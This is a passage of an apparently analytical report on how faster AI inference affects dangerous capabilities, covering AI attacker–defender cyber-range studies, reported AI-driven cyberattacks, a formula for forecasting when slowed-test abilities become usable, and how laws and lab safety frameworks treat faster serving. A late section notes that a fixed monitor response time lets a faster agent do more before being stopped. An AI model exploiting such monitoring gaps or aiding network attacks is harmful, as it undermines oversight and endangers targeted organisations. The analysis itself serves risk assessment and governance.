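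*Dynamic Cyber Ranges* (2026) compares simulated networks with and without such defenders. AI attackers succeeded 41% to 100% of the time on undefended networks and 0% to 55% of the time on defended ones. On a simulated company network, the defender tripled the time the attacker needed and cut the number of machines the attacker took over by 45%. On a simulated military network, the defender kept the attacker out of all 15 machines. Some effective defences cost as little as $1.31 per session.

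In a follow-up study, *Synthetic APTs* (Balassone, Mayoral-Vilches and colleagues, 2026), Claude Opus 4.6 attacked two networks ten times each. An AI defender had a 30-minute head start, during which it could tighten security. Each session lasted about six hours in total. On the company network, the attacker won all ten runs and took over between 2 and 12 machines. On the military network, all ten runs ended in a successful defence or a stalemate. The pattern was the same with both defender models the researchers used.

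The network's layout may have mattered because it determined how long the attack took. In the earlier experiments, an attacker without an opponent needed about 4 hours to take over the company network and 48 hours to take over the military one. The attacker in the later tests had about 5.5 hours. Balassone and colleagues doubt that more time would have changed the outcome, because the attackers on the military network had run out of promising approaches and were repeating themselves. If they are right, the attackers were limited by ability as well as speed.

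Several of the researchers work for Alias Robotics, which supplies AI models for cyber defence and so has an interest in showing that AI defenders work. *Synthetic APTs* also describes the earlier result as a reduction "by 0–55%", but the original paper reported a reduction to 0–55%, which is a much larger effect.

Both studies show that an AI defender can stop some attacks that would otherwise succeed. Neither varied the attacker's speed, so they don't show how much faster the attacker would have to be to succeed despite the defender. Researchers could measure this by running the same attack against the same defender at several speeds, as Aggarwal and Welleck did with their games.

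### AI-assisted attacks in 2026

In November 2025, Anthropic reported that a Chinese state-sponsored group had used Claude to attack about 30 organisations. Claude did an estimated 80% to 90% of the work, and people stepped in at a few decision points. Only a small number of the attacks succeeded.

A year later, on 24 November 2026, the NCSC reported "a marked rise" in such attacks since September (Martin, 2026, *UK cyber agency seeing ‘marked rise’ in AI-driven attacks*). Attackers had used AI agents built for security testing against organisations in several sectors. Many combined these agents with cheap open-weight models, even though such models are several months behind the best closed ones on cyber tasks.

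The NCSC judged that the agents worked faster than human attackers, searched more thoroughly, learned from failures at once and cost little to run. A mistake that might once have gone unnoticed for years could now be found in minutes. But none of the weaknesses were new, and the agents' tools gave attackers nothing they could not already get. Good security practice would have prevented nearly everything the NCSC had seen. The agents were also noisy enough for defenders to detect easily, although the NCSC warned that future ones might be stealthier.

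This suggests that AI has so far mostly reduced the time and cost of attacks that were already possible. That can still do a lot of harm, because an organisation with an old weakness may have been safe only because no human attacker had taken the time to look for it.

Epoch AI and the polling company Ipsos surveyed US adults about cyber incidents in June and September 2026 and detected no rise in the share affected.

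The polls and the NCSC's judgment are compatible. The second poll took place in the month when the rise described by the NCSC began, and the NCSC hears mainly from British organisations. People may also not know that someone has broken into a company that holds their data, and a poll can miss a small change. The polls are better evidence against a large, immediate increase in harm to individuals after the capable models of mid-2026 than against a later rise in attacks on organisations.

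### Whether speed helps attackers or defenders more

Defenders already use fast AI too, for repairing software. At the start of November, NCSC chief executive Richard Horne said that AI was helping people find and fix flaws faster than ever. *UK faces ‘unprecedented rise’ in cyberattacks in coming months, warns cyber chief* (Martin, 2026) quotes him as saying that some large companies were fixing hundreds of flaws in a single update. The developers of the Linux kernel, the core of an operating system that runs much of the internet, had patched more than a thousand flaws in a month. At that point, experts had not yet seen a matching rise in exploitation.

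However, a published patch protects only the machines that install it. If AI cuts the time to write a patch from a week to a day but the owner still takes 32 days to install it, the total falls only from 39 days to 33. Phones and web browsers that update themselves benefit much more from faster patch writing than a hospital that has to test every change on old equipment.

Once an attacker is inside a network, defenders must detect the attack, decide what to do and contain it before the attacker reaches the goal. Suppose an attack takes 90 minutes, and the defenders need 20 minutes to detect it, 40 for a manager to approve a response and 10 to carry it out. They contain it with 20 minutes to spare. If AI makes both sides' technical work four times faster but the manager still takes 40 minutes, the attack takes 22.5 minutes and the defence takes 47.5 (5 + 40 + 2.5), so the attacker succeeds.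 If the software could act without approval, the defence would take 7.5 minutes and contain the attack in time.

David Chismon, the NCSC's chief technology officer for architecture, doubts that most organisations can remove that approval soon. *AI is set to help cyber attackers much more than defenders* (Martin, 2026) summarises his argument. An attacker's software can usually detect whether an attack worked, and a failed attempt often does the attacker little harm. Defensive software has no such clear sign of success, and because it acts on systems the organisation needs, a mistake can shut down the business just as an attack would. A person therefore has to weigh the risk and take responsibility for the decision.

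Two studies support parts of this argument. *Beyond Success Rate* (2026) found that larger budgets helped some models solve offensive puzzles but did not improve models' investigation of attacks in the same way. *A Cyber Range Evaluation of Inductive Autonomous Network Incident Response Agents* (2026) reports on 134 simulated attacks against automated defenders. The defender that limited damage most also had the highest defence costs, and a defender with lower costs had the best overall score.

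Chismon proposes judging automation partly by how far its effects reach and whether people can undo them. Disconnecting one employee's laptop for ten minutes does little harm if it turns out to be a mistake, so an organisation could let software do it immediately. Shutting down a payment system or a power plant's controls is much harder to justify without a person's approval, and attackers would gain the most from speed when targeting those systems.

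The UK government is developing Cyber Shield, a programme in which AI agents would find and fix weaknesses across government networks and critical infrastructure. But Chismon considers autonomous defence too immature to rely on and expects attackers to gain more from AI, at least in the short term. If that is right, faster models will do the most damage at organisations that patch slowly and need a person to approve every response, even if both sides have the same models.

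## From a slowed-down test to a date

Slowing down a test can help predict when a dangerous capability will become usable, but only if speed is what limits that capability. This is true of some attacks on well-defended networks, but not of the search for unknown software flaws.

### Where speed is the main limit

| Capability | Deadline | Is speed the main limit? | What else limits it |
|---|---|---|---|
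| Finding unknown software flaws | None, unless someone else finds the flaw first | No | Skill, budget |
| Attacking a published flaw before owners patch it | Hours to weeks | Partly | Skill, number of exposed machines |
| Taking over a network with active defenders | Minutes to days | Yes, if the defenders respond quickly | Stealth, skill, the network's layout |
| Replacing a face or voice on a live call | Fractions of a second | Not since 2024 | A believable story, knowledge of the victim |
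| Phone fraud by an AI alone | About a second per reply | Partly | Sounding human, providers' monitoring |
| Persuasion in written chats | Minutes | No | Reaching people who will chat |
| Guiding a drone to a target that a pilot chose | Fractions of a second | No, narrow software can already do it | Supply of chips, weight, power |
| General-purpose robots near moving people | Fractions of a second | Partly | Reliability in unfamiliar places |
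| Help with biological weapons | Days to months | No | Laboratory skill, materials, equipment |

The third column gives judgements, not measurements.

Biological weapons are the clearest contrast with the fast tasks. Someone who asks an AI system why a laboratory procedure failed can wait an hour for the answer, because growing cells takes days and ordering equipment can take weeks. If a project needs 300 days of laboratory work and a model spends 10 hours in total answering questions, a model 14 times faster would save about nine hours. The Japanese cult Aum Shinrikyo had money, laboratories and trained scientists in the early 1990s, but its attempts to make biological weapons failed. A slow model that gives good advice could be about as dangerous here as a fast one, so forecasting a model's speed does little to help estimate the risk.

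### The calculation

For a task that does depend on speed, a forecaster can get from a test to a date in five steps:

1. Run the same task with the same model at several slowdown factors.
2. Choose a success rate that would matter in practice, such as a competent person's.
3. Read off the slowdown at which the model reaches that rate. This is the required speed-up, *S*.
4. Estimate *g*, the factor by which the whole loop of seeing, deciding and acting gets faster each year without a loss of quality.
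5. Calculate the number of years.

After *t* years the loop is *g*ᵗ times faster, and the model reaches the target when *g*ᵗ equals *S*. Solving for *t* gives:

years = ln *S* ÷ ln *g*

In the games of Aggarwal and Welleck, for example, GPT-6 Astra solved 17% at a 4-fold slowdown and 48% at a 16-fold slowdown, and the human player solved 45% at normal speed. Since 45% is 28/31 of the way from 17% to 48%, interpolating on a logarithmic scale of slowdown gives an *S* of 4 × 4^(28/31), or about 14. A linear scale gives about 15, so the choice of scale matters little here.

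If the loop gets 3 times faster each year, Astra matches the human player after 2.4 years, in early 2029. If it gets 10 times faster, this takes 1.1 years, which gives late 2027. Both dates are counted from October 2026, when the results came out, and both values of *g* are assumptions.

The calculation also treats slowing the game 14 times as equivalent to running the model 14 times faster. This is slightly off because sending a click and receiving the next screenshot takes up to about 50 milliseconds in these tests, however fast the model is. That delay is small compared with a decision shortened from 10 seconds to 0.7 seconds. At a 64-fold speed-up, the decision takes only 0.16 seconds, and the delay can be about a third as long.

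The forecaster also needs to test more than one model setting. *Win Fast or Lose Slow* (2025) used simulated high-frequency trading and a fighting game to study the trade-off between response time and decision quality. It reports that live performance is best at some balance between the two. That balance shifts as hardware gets faster.

### What is known about yearly growth in speed

Direct measurements of *g* are scarce, and it is easy to use figures for other quantities in its place. Epoch AI (2026) estimates that AI chip performance per dollar has grown by 49% a year since 2023. In a study of whether computing power will run short, Epoch AI also found that the world's capacity to run AI models more than triples each year. Neither figure measures how fast a single request runs.

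According to Erdil, each new generation of NVIDIA chips has generated about 25% more tokens per second at a fixed cost per token. If a generation lasts two years, a 14-fold speed-up from new chips alone would take about 24 years.

Better algorithms probably contribute more. Gundlach and colleagues attribute a 3-fold yearly fall in prices to them. If speed improved by the same factor, *g* would be about 3, which is a plausible middle value but not an established one. A value of 10 would require faster serving, shorter reasoning and smaller models at the same time.

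Tadepalli (2026), in *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion*, modelled whether AI could speed up its own development without additional chips or human researchers. Progress kept accelerating in 49% of the simulations. The rate at which AI gets more research done with the same computing power accounted for 45% of the uncertainty about this outcome, and published estimates of that rate differ by a factor of ten. If progress did accelerate in this way, *g* would rise over time, and a forecast with a constant *g* would probably give too late a date.

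### What the method would have predicted in the past

The formula can also be applied to earlier cases in which a slow system succeeded and a fast one followed.

| Transition | Required speed-up | Forecast at *g* = 3 | Forecast at *g* = 10 | Actual time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Telephone transcription, from the 10x systems of 2003 to real time | 10 | 2.1 years | 1.0 years | about 1 year |
| Olympiad mathematics, from AlphaProof in 2024 to the students' time limit | 16 to 48 | 2.5 to 3.5 years | 1.2 to 1.7 years | 1 year |
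| Robot control, from RT-2 in 2023 to 50 commands per second | 17 to 50 | 2.6 to 3.6 years | 1.2 to 1.7 years | about 1 year |

At *g* = 3, the forecast would have been at least a year too late every time. At *g* = 10, it would have been right for speech and somewhat late for the others.

This doesn't show that 10 is the right value for future tasks. The table leaves out tasks that stayed too slow. The fast systems also differed from the slow ones, so the table measures how soon any fast solution appeared, not the growth in speed that the formula assumes.

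The speech case also shows why a forecaster needs results at several speeds. A forecast based on the 480x system of 2003 would have been 5.6 years at *g* = 3, even though the best 10x system was almost as accurate.

### Taking account of a fast tier

A faster service may already be on sale when the test results come out. OpenAI's 14-times-faster tier for GPT-5.6 Sol would make the whole loop about 3.9 times faster if generating tokens took up 80% of the time. If Astra gained as much, it would still need to become about 3.6 times faster, which would take 1.2 years at *g* = 3.

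Astra's own tier offers a smaller gain, up to 8 times the standard speed according to Harris. With the same assumed 80%, the loop becomes 3.3 times faster. That leaves a factor of 4.2, so the forecast is 1.3 years, or early 2028.

The assumption that Astra spends 80% of each step generating tokens affects the forecast more than the choice between the two tiers. If Astra spends only half of each step generating tokens, the 8-fold tier makes the loop 1.8 times faster and the forecast rises to 1.9 years. A forecaster can measure the actual share by logging when each request starts, when the first token arrives and when the action takes effect.

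### Better models and programs that need no model

The formula assumes the model stays the same, but developers will probably replace Astra long before it runs 14 times faster. Suppose a successor solves 10 percentage points more of the games at every speed. It would need only a 9-fold speed-up to reach 45%, and the forecast at *g* = 3 would fall from 2.4 years to 2.0.

A new model may help less in live tasks than its general scores suggest. Epoch AI found that the best scores on its general index have risen by 14 points a year since September 2024, when the first reasoning models appeared. Models that do not reason before answering have gained only 6 points a year. If a task leaves no time for long reasoning, the lower rate may be the better guide. Gundlach and colleagues found that running the leading models on a benchmark costs 3 to 18 times more each year, because the models are larger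 and reason for longer. A new model can therefore do worse than its predecessor under a time limit, even if it does better without one.

Developers can also remove the slow model from the loop. Zheng, Ren and He (2026), in *Program Distillation*, had language models write control programs and improve them through repeated tests. The finished program then acted without the model. They express the advantage of this approach with a simple relation:

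live score = score without time pressure − loss caused by delay

Astra scored 75% in the paused games and 9% live, a loss of 66 points. A much weaker program that scored 40% in paused games and lost 5 points to delay would score 35% live, beating Astra by 26 points without faster hardware.

Zheng and colleagues tested the approach on 27 well-known control tasks, such as balancing a pole and landing a spacecraft. The models began with simple programs that averaged 0.204 on a scale from 0 to 1. Claude Opus 5 raised the average to 0.728. The best neural network trained by trial and error reached 0.656, and a decision model that chose every action itself reached 0.239. Claude's programs completed all the tests in 96 seconds on an ordinary processor, while the decision model took almost 74 hours on a graphics card. Writing and improving the programs took 23 hours, or less than an hour per task.

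These tasks suit the approach unusually well because the programs received exact measurements instead of pictures, and the models could repeat each task many times before the final test. An attacker inside an unfamiliar network has neither advantage. But where someone can build a good simulation in advance, a working program may arrive years before the date the formula gives.

### Gains that forecasters count twice

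A forecast can give too early a date if it counts the same improvement twice. At standard speed, Astra finishes a task about 2.9 times faster than GPT-5.6 Sol if it needs 70% fewer tokens. This figure already includes the gain from shorter responses. If a forecaster took it as a typical yearly gain and multiplied it by 3.3 to allow for shorter responses, *g* would be 9.7, and the 14-fold speed-up would seem to take 1.2 years instead of 2.5.

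The same mistake can happen with fast tiers. A forecaster who subtracts the gain from Ultrafast at the start should not estimate *g* from a period in which most of the growth came from launching such tiers. Smaller models cause a similar problem because they generate tokens faster and cost less to run, so they affect both speed and price figures.

A faster model also helps Astra less when it uses scripts, because a script clicks without waiting for the model. Allowing Astra to run code raised its live score to 31%, about as much as slowing the games by a factor of seven or eight. If the fast tier's 3.3-fold gain applied in full on top of this, the combined factor would be about 25, more than the 14 required, and Astra could already match the human player. Running Astra on its fast tier with code allowed would show whether it does, and would take days instead of years.

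### Targets that speed alone cannot reach

The formula gives no date for a target score higher than any on the curve. Astra solved 57% of the games at a 64-fold slowdown, where the curve ends. Its score might rise a little at slower speeds, but nothing in the results suggests it would reach 90%. Extending the curve up to 90% would give a date with no evidence behind it, so a forecaster who needs that score has to predict when a better model will arrive.

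Some real tasks do need rates that high, because one late action can undo everything before it. Pan and colleagues show a recorded game of Temple in which the runner hits a barrier 0.48 seconds after the model's last observation, because the command to jump arrived late. Their scores only partly reflect this problem, because a later crash does not reduce them.

Small error rates add up over a long task. If each action has a 99% chance of being correct and on time, and any mistake makes the whole task fail, a task of 100 actions succeeds only 37% of the time. At 99.9% per action, it succeeds 90% of the time. The forecast should use the success rate that the user would need. A rate of 45% may be plenty for a fraudster who can call a thousand people, but a robot that works near children needs a far higher rate.

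### Giving a range

The human score in Astra's example is uncertain, and the true rate could be anywhere from about 26% to 66%. The table shows the forecasts for three targets, before adjusting for the fast tier. The highest target, 57%, is Astra's best score in a game that kept moving.

| Yearly growth in speed | 26% target (*S* = 6) | 45% target (*S* = 14) | 57% target (*S* = 64) |
|---|---|---|---|
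| 1.5 times | 4.4 years | 6.5 years | 10.3 years |
| 3 times | 1.6 years | 2.4 years | 3.8 years |
| 10 times | 0.8 years | 1.1 years | 1.8 years |

If the true human rate is 66%, speed alone may never be enough.

A forecaster can turn such a table into probabilities by assigning a range to each uncertain number and calculating the date for many random combinations. A simple version varies only *g*. Suppose Astra's fast tier leaves a factor of 4.2, and every value of ln *g* between ln 1.5 and ln 10 is equally likely. The median forecast is then 1.1 years, with an 80% interval of 0.7 to 2.4 years. Counting from October 2026, the median falls in late 2027 and the interval runs from mid-2027 to early 2029.

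The range extends further on the late side because slow growth delays the date more than fast growth brings it forward. It is also too narrow because it ignores uncertainty in *S* and in the share of time spent generating tokens. A full forecast would vary these too and include how often the target was unreachable.

### The best service and cheap hardware

The dates so far apply to the frontier, where someone can buy the best model on the fastest service. A diffusion date is when many people can use the same capability on cheap hardware they control. A capability that only a few closely monitored customers can use poses a different risk from one that anyone can run at home.

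The usual lag of 6 to 12 months doesn't account for speed, so adding it to the frontier date is not enough. Qwen3.8-27B, which is small enough to run on a gaming graphics card, solved only 2% of the untimed games, while Astra solved 66%. The wait for a small model that can solve these games may well be longer than a year.

Whether such a model would then be fast enough depends on its design. Suppose Astra takes 10 seconds per decision and spends 8 of them writing about 376 tokens. A 14-fold speed-up would cut the decision time to 0.71 seconds. An RTX 5090 running a model that uses all of its 31 billion weights for every token would need at least 3.5 seconds to write that many tokens, which is five times too long. At *g* = 3, closing that gap would take almost another year and a half. If the model used only 3 billion of its weights for each token, the same card could in theory write them in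 0.34 seconds, and the model would meet the deadline as soon as it had the ability.

A forecaster can also speed up a task to measure how much slower a system could run and still succeed. Pan and colleagues, for example, ran their games at 1.5 and 2 times normal speed. If a system succeeds with the game at double speed, it should also succeed with the game at normal speed on hardware that runs the whole loop half as fast. Such tests can show that cheap hardware is nearly fast enough before anyone has tried it.

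A capability may also reach attackers sooner if they accept a lower success rate. Gundlach and colleagues found that, on a test of graduate-level science questions, open-weight models offered most of the best results at low and medium prices, while closed models made the fewest errors.

### Published forecasts of agent benchmarks

*Forecasting Frontier Language Model Agent Capabilities* (Pimpale, Højmark and colleagues, 2025) compares six methods for predicting when AI agents will reach a given benchmark score. The method chosen for the paper's forecasts first fits a straight line to the leading models' general ratings over time. These ratings are based on people's votes between pairs of answers. The method then fits an S-shaped curve that converts a model's rating into a benchmark score.

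The methods were tested by fitting each one to older models and predicting the scores of newer ones. The two-step method had a typical error of 9.5 percentage points, compared with 12.5 for a direct fit of scores to release dates. Some of these tests covered only about two months, so they provide little evidence about longer forecasts.

In early 2025, the method predicted that by January 2026 the best agents would solve 87% of SWE-bench Verified, a test of repairing real software, and that agents with simple supporting software would solve 54%. Anthropic reported 80.9% for Claude Opus 4.5 in November 2025, so the 87% forecast was a few points too high.

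That difference in supporting software changed the dates by almost two years. Pimpale and colleagues expected agents to reach 90% around March 2026 with the best software and in January 2028 with a simple version. Whether a model can run code or only click has a similar effect on a forecast about speed.

Their ranges also extended much further after the best estimate than before it. For a test of AI research tasks, the best estimate for matching human experts was December 2026, with a 95% range from August 2025 to May 2033.

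Pimpale and colleagues predict how better models raise scores, but their method doesn't account for response time. The speed formula includes response time but holds the model fixed. Combining the two would require testing several generations of models at the same set of slowdown factors. A forecaster could then predict how the whole curve moves and read off the score at the speed expected in each year.

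Growth may also slow. In *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns*, Whitfill, Snodin and Becker (2025) modelled the length of the tasks that AI agents can complete, measured by how long the tasks take a person. In their model, the growth rate of this length is proportional to the growth rate of the computing power used for research and training. Using OpenAI's spending projections, they found that slower growth in computing power would delay 50% success on month-long tasks from 2029 to 2033, and 80% success by seven years.

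The delay estimates assume that computing power, not researchers' work, limits progress, so the delay would be shorter if AI systems took over much of the research. A slowdown would also lengthen the speed formula's forecasts. If ln *g* halved, every forecast would double, and Astra's would rise from 2.4 years to 4.8.

### How small test budgets delay warnings

Tests at high slowdown factors take a lot of time and money. A game that takes a person 2.2 minutes lasts more than two hours when it runs 64 times slower, so evaluators with little time or money may drop the slowest tests first. In *On Forecasting Lags in AI Risk Evaluation*, Bova (2025) simulated a similar problem with difficult tasks. The simulated evaluators track AI systems from 2025 to 2030 to learn when one can do work that takes a person about two weeks. Longer tasks cost more to test, and evaluators who can't afford them all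 leave out the hardest ones.

Bova compared two ways of using the remaining results. Evaluators who added up success rates, with more weight for harder tasks, noticed the crossing late and sometimes missed it. Evaluators who fitted an S-shaped logistic curve relating success to difficulty noticed it on time, even with a much smaller budget. The simulation favours the logistic method because it generates the results from the same kind of curve, which real results may not follow.

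Suppose evaluators had tested Astra only up to the 4-fold slowdown and seen only the scores of 9% and 17%. A straight line through these points on a logarithmic scale reaches 45% at a speed-up of 512, which takes 5.7 years at *g* = 3. A logistic curve through the same points gives a speed-up of 56 and 3.7 years, while the full set of tests gives a speed-up of 14 and 2.4 years. The logistic curve removes more than half of the error in the date, but the evaluators would still expect the capability more than a year too late. One test at a 16-fold slowdown would have corrected most of the remaining error, so evaluators with a small budget do better to test fewer games at widely spaced speeds than many games at nearly normal speed.

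## How laws and company safety rules treat a capable but slow model

Most rules for advanced AI depend on how much computing went into training a model or on what the model can do in tests, and few mention how fast it responds. Some rules cover a model that is dangerous only when it has extra time, others don't, and several let the developer decide.

Suppose evaluators find that a model can take over a defended computer network at a dangerous rate when the rest of the simulation runs 16 times slower than normal, but not when it runs 4 times slower. A year later, its provider starts selling the same model with output 14 times faster. Whether the model is now dangerous depends on how much of its time it spends generating tokens. If that share is 80%, the model works 3.9 times faster overall, which is not enough. If it is 95%, the model works 8.5 times faster, which may be enough. Someone has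 to retest the model to find out, but few rules clearly require this.

### Training computation in the EU's AI Act

The EU's AI Act gives companies whose general-purpose models pose "systemic risk" extra duties to test these models, reduce the risks and report serious incidents. According to the Act's text as of 27 July 2026, on the European Commission's *Article 51* page, a model falls into this category if it has high-impact capabilities. The law presumes that it does if its training took more than 10²⁵ arithmetic operations.

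Training usually takes about six operations per weight for each token of training text. A model that uses all 100 billion weights for every token therefore passes the threshold after about 17 trillion tokens. If the model in the test case is one of the world's best, it was probably above the threshold from the start, so its provider probably had the extra duties while the model was still slow. The faster tier involves no further training, so it doesn't change the model's total training operations.

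A small model is more likely to stay below the threshold. Training a model with 30 billion weights on 20 trillion tokens of text takes 3.6 × 10²⁴ operations, about a third of the threshold. Small models are also often the fastest, so the presumption may not cover the model that first performs a dangerous task at normal speed.

The Commission can still place such a model in the category by an individual decision. Annex XIII of the Act (reproduced at artificialintelligenceact.eu) lists the criteria, which include the model's size, training data, training computation, benchmark results, autonomy and "scalability", the tools it can use, and how many people and businesses use it. Response time is not on the list, though the Commission could argue that speed is part of scalability.

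The European Commission could also make speed an explicit criterion without a new law, because it has the power to update Annex XIII, according to its *Article 52* page. California's Transparency in Frontier AI Act uses a training computation threshold of 10²⁶ operations, so serving a model faster doesn't bring it under that law either.

### What the EU's Code of Practice adds

The AI Act leaves many details to a voluntary Code of Practice, as the European Commission explains. Companies that don't follow the Code have to show in another way that they comply with the Act. The Commission has been able to enforce these duties since 2 August 2026, according to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Overview of the Code of Practice* (2025).

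The Code's *Safety and Security Chapter* (2025) generally calls for state-of-the-art methods unless a company can rule out systemic risk with simpler ones. This applies to elicitation, which means getting a model to show its full ability in a test. The Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Elicitation for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (2025) says elicitation must match both what potential misusers could achieve and the setting in which the company expects people to use the model. Companies can meet this requirement by adjusting the computing budget, rate limits and tools, among other things.

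For a slow model, those two standards can lead to different tests. In the expected setting, the network's defenders work at normal speed. But a well-funded attacker may run the model on faster hardware or prepare parts of the attack in advance, and a slowed test is closer to those conditions. The Institute noted that companies reported flexible token limits in their cyber tests, but such limits don't measure how much faster the model would need to be.

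The Code also asks companies to estimate when they will have a model that exceeds the highest risk tier any of their models has reached. They can give a range of dates or probabilities but must state their assumptions. METR (2025), a research organisation that tests AI models, included such estimates in a template for company frameworks. A company that forecasts only the abilities of its future models would miss the test case, in which an existing model becomes more dangerous.

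The Code requires companies to include a safety margin when they decide whether a risk is acceptable. The margin must allow for improvements after the assessment and for tests that underestimate the model, but the Code doesn't specify how large it must be. A company could therefore accept the model in the test case if it allows for a 4-fold speed-up, but not if it allows for a 20-fold one.

The Code comes closer than the Act to covering faster serving. It lists rapid inference, meaning fast generation of output, as a source of risk. It also lists a larger computing budget for running a model as an example of a change that may require the provider to update its safety report. If the faster tier seriously undermines the reasons for accepting the risk, the provider has to reassess that risk. But the provider makes that judgment, and a provider that never ran a slowed test might see no reason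 for concern.

### What makes companies test again

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) contains the company's own rules for the most severe risks, and its *Frontier Governance Framework* explains how the company meets the legal requirements in Europe and California. The other main texts are Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026) and Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026).

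| Document | What can lead to a new assessment | Does faster serving of an unchanged model count? |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, Preparedness Framework | A new frontier model, or a significant change in how OpenAI offers an existing one | Possibly, if OpenAI considers the change significant |
| OpenAI, Frontier Governance Framework | Reason to believe that a model's risk has materially changed | Possibly, but it is not one of the examples |
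| Google DeepMind, Frontier Safety Framework | A new frontier model, or a later version with material gains in capability | Not by itself |

The Preparedness Framework gives three examples of a significant change: letting users fine-tune a model, releasing its weights, and adding significant new features. Even then, a new assessment is necessary only if the existing reports no longer reasonably apply. An internal group of OpenAI leaders decides unclear cases.

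OpenAI also tries to measure everything an attacker could get out of a model, using the most capable settings. But when Tang and colleagues raised GPT-5.6 Sol's reasoning effort, its score rose in paused environments and fell in live ones. An evaluator who tests only the highest effort may therefore underestimate what a model can do against a deadline.

Another gap concerns smaller versions of a model. OpenAI ordinarily requires no additional safety measures for versions it distils or compresses from a model that did not reach its "High" threshold, unless there is reason to believe that their capability has significantly increased. A version with slightly lower test scores and much faster responses could be more dangerous than the original if the original was only too slow, rather than lacking the ability.

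Under its Frontier Governance Framework, OpenAI decides every six months whether to update the reports on its most capable models. It considers an update unnecessary if a model's capabilities have not materially changed, so it could decide not to update the report on a model that has only become faster. The check can also come too late, because a much faster version can appear within weeks of a model's release. Sol's 14-times-faster tier appeared five weeks after the model itself.

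Google DeepMind checks for material changes after each post-training run, the further training that follows a model's basic training. Faster serving doesn't require such a run, so the new tier in the test case would not automatically lead to a new assessment. The company can test more often if progress is so fast that its safety buffer no longer seems adequate. It also monitors models after release, so it could still discover the problem.

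Anthropic's capability thresholds cover chemical and biological weapons, sabotage by AI systems, and automated research. None includes a response time, but the research threshold includes a cost limit. Anthropic considers it met if its models could replace all its research scientists and engineers at no more than about five times the cost. If the standard service cost as much as the staff, a tier six times as expensive, like Ultrafast for GPT-6 Astra, would exceed that limit. The threshold is also met if AI work dramatically accelerates progress, which Anthropic defines roughly as two years' progress in one year. Faster serving could contribute to that acceleration.

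Anthropic committed in its first Responsible Scaling Policy to pausing if it could not put adequate protections in place before a model reached the next capability level, as GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0* explains. The current policy relies more on public Risk Reports, which assess the models' abilities, the threats and the protections together. Anthropic could discuss a faster tier in such a report, but an unchanged model would not meet a capability threshold just because it responds faster.

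### Ultrafast and the time available to monitors

OpenAI's announcement of Ultrafast for GPT-5.6 Sol does not mention a safety assessment of the faster service, though the company may have done one. It did limit the preview to selected customers. It planned to learn from their work where the speed was most useful and to use the findings as it expanded access.

A faster tier can weaken the safeguards around a model even if it gives the model no dangerous ability. Under the Preparedness Framework, OpenAI can rely on monitoring if the monitoring stops malicious users within an acceptable time. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) describes the company's monitoring of internal training and tests. The company aims to issue an alert within 30 minutes after the system detects something concerning. Staff then have another 30 minutes to rule out a false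 alarm before they are expected to pause the activity.

Sol can write about 97,000 tokens in 30 minutes at its standard speed and up to 1.35 million on Ultrafast. OpenAI built this monitoring for its own research, and Ultrafast customers may have different safeguards. But if a monitor takes a fixed time to respond, a faster agent can do more before someone stops it. Reviewers of a fast tier therefore need to test the safeguards as well as the model.

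### Memory bandwidth in US export rules

US export controls on chips come closest to a legal limit on output speed. They have mainly limited arithmetic speed, but a chip generating text for one user spends most of its time reading weights from memory. NVIDIA's H20, designed for the Chinese market, does about 15% as much arithmetic per second as an H100 but reads memory about 20% faster. With Llama 3 70B and one request at a time, the H20's theoretical maximum is 29 tokens per second, compared with 24 for the H100.

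In April 2025, NVIDIA disclosed that the US government had started to require a licence for exports to China of the H20 and of other chips that matched its memory or interconnect bandwidth. A later rule, the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026), took effect on 15 January 2026. It moved some chips for China and Macau from a presumption of denial to case-by-case review. To qualify, a chip has to stay below two limits:

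- Its total processing performance, a measure of arithmetic speed, must be less than 21,000.
- Its total DRAM bandwidth, the rate at which it exchanges data with its main memory chips, must be less than 6,500 gigabytes per second.

NVIDIA's H200 and AMD's MI325X meet both limits. Exporters also have to meet other conditions, including a cap on each product's total computing performance shipped to China and Macau, set at half of what they have shipped to US customers, and a check of every shipment by an independent laboratory in the United States.

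The bandwidth limit restricts the speed of a single chip, not of a service. A chip at the limit could generate at most 46 tokens per second with Llama 3 70B, but several chips can share the work and exceed that. The definition also covers only DRAM, while Cerebras achieves its speed by keeping weights in memory on the chip. A Cerebras wafer would exceed the limit on arithmetic anyway, but smaller chips of this kind might not. Groq's first chip has no DRAM, reads its on-chip memory at about 80,000 gigabytes per second, and falls below both limits. Each chip holds so little data that a large model needs hundreds of them.

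AI Frontiers' *High-Bandwidth Memory* (2026) argues that gaps in US policy on the fast memory used in AI chips are helping China catch up. Even without those gaps, export rules would not help much in the test case, because they don't restrict an American provider that speeds up its own model in an American data centre. They mainly affect how quickly others can run models they have downloaded.

### Three ways to treat a slow result

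A regulator or company could treat a model as already having an ability if it shows that ability in a test with the clock stopped or slowed. AISI comes closest to this view. It argues that a score still rising when a test reaches its budget limit is only a lower bound, and that evaluators should report how the score changes with the budget. Counting such abilities as already present requires no forecast of future speeds and removes any incentive for a developer to keep a model slow until the tests are over.

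However, AISI's argument concerns token budgets, which attackers can increase by buying more tokens, but they can't make a company's security team work 16 times slower. Counting a slowed result as present therefore goes further than AISI does. OpenAI already does something similar for abilities without a deadline. Its *Path to Astra* rated GPT-6 Astra "Critical" for cybersecurity because the model could find and exploit unknown flaws in many well-protected systems without step-by-step guidance, a threshold that doesn't include speed.

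Another option is to regulate only the capabilities a model can use successfully in real time. None of the companies or agencies discussed here argues for this, but there is a good case for it. A model that always loses to the defenders it faces does no harm in that way, even if it would beat slower defenders. Safeguards cost money and can block useful work, so a regulator should have evidence that a threat is real before requiring them. A provider that hosts its own model can also test a faster tier before selling it, and delay the launch if the model fails the test.

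The remaining option is to use the slowed result as an early warning. The developer starts preparing safeguards and sets a date or a speed at which it will test again. Google DeepMind's framework comes closest to this, with "alert thresholds" meant to flag when a model may reach a critical level before the next full assessment. An alert leads to a response plan. OpenAI starts work on safeguards when a model appears likely to cross a threshold, before formally deciding that it has. Neither company ties its warning to serving speed, so retesting when the model reaches a set speed is a proposal, not current practice.

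### False alarms

GPT-6 Astra solved 75% of Aggarwal and Welleck's games with the clock stopped, but only 9% at normal speed. A rule that counted every stopped-clock success as a present ability would therefore have greatly overstated what the model could do in real time.

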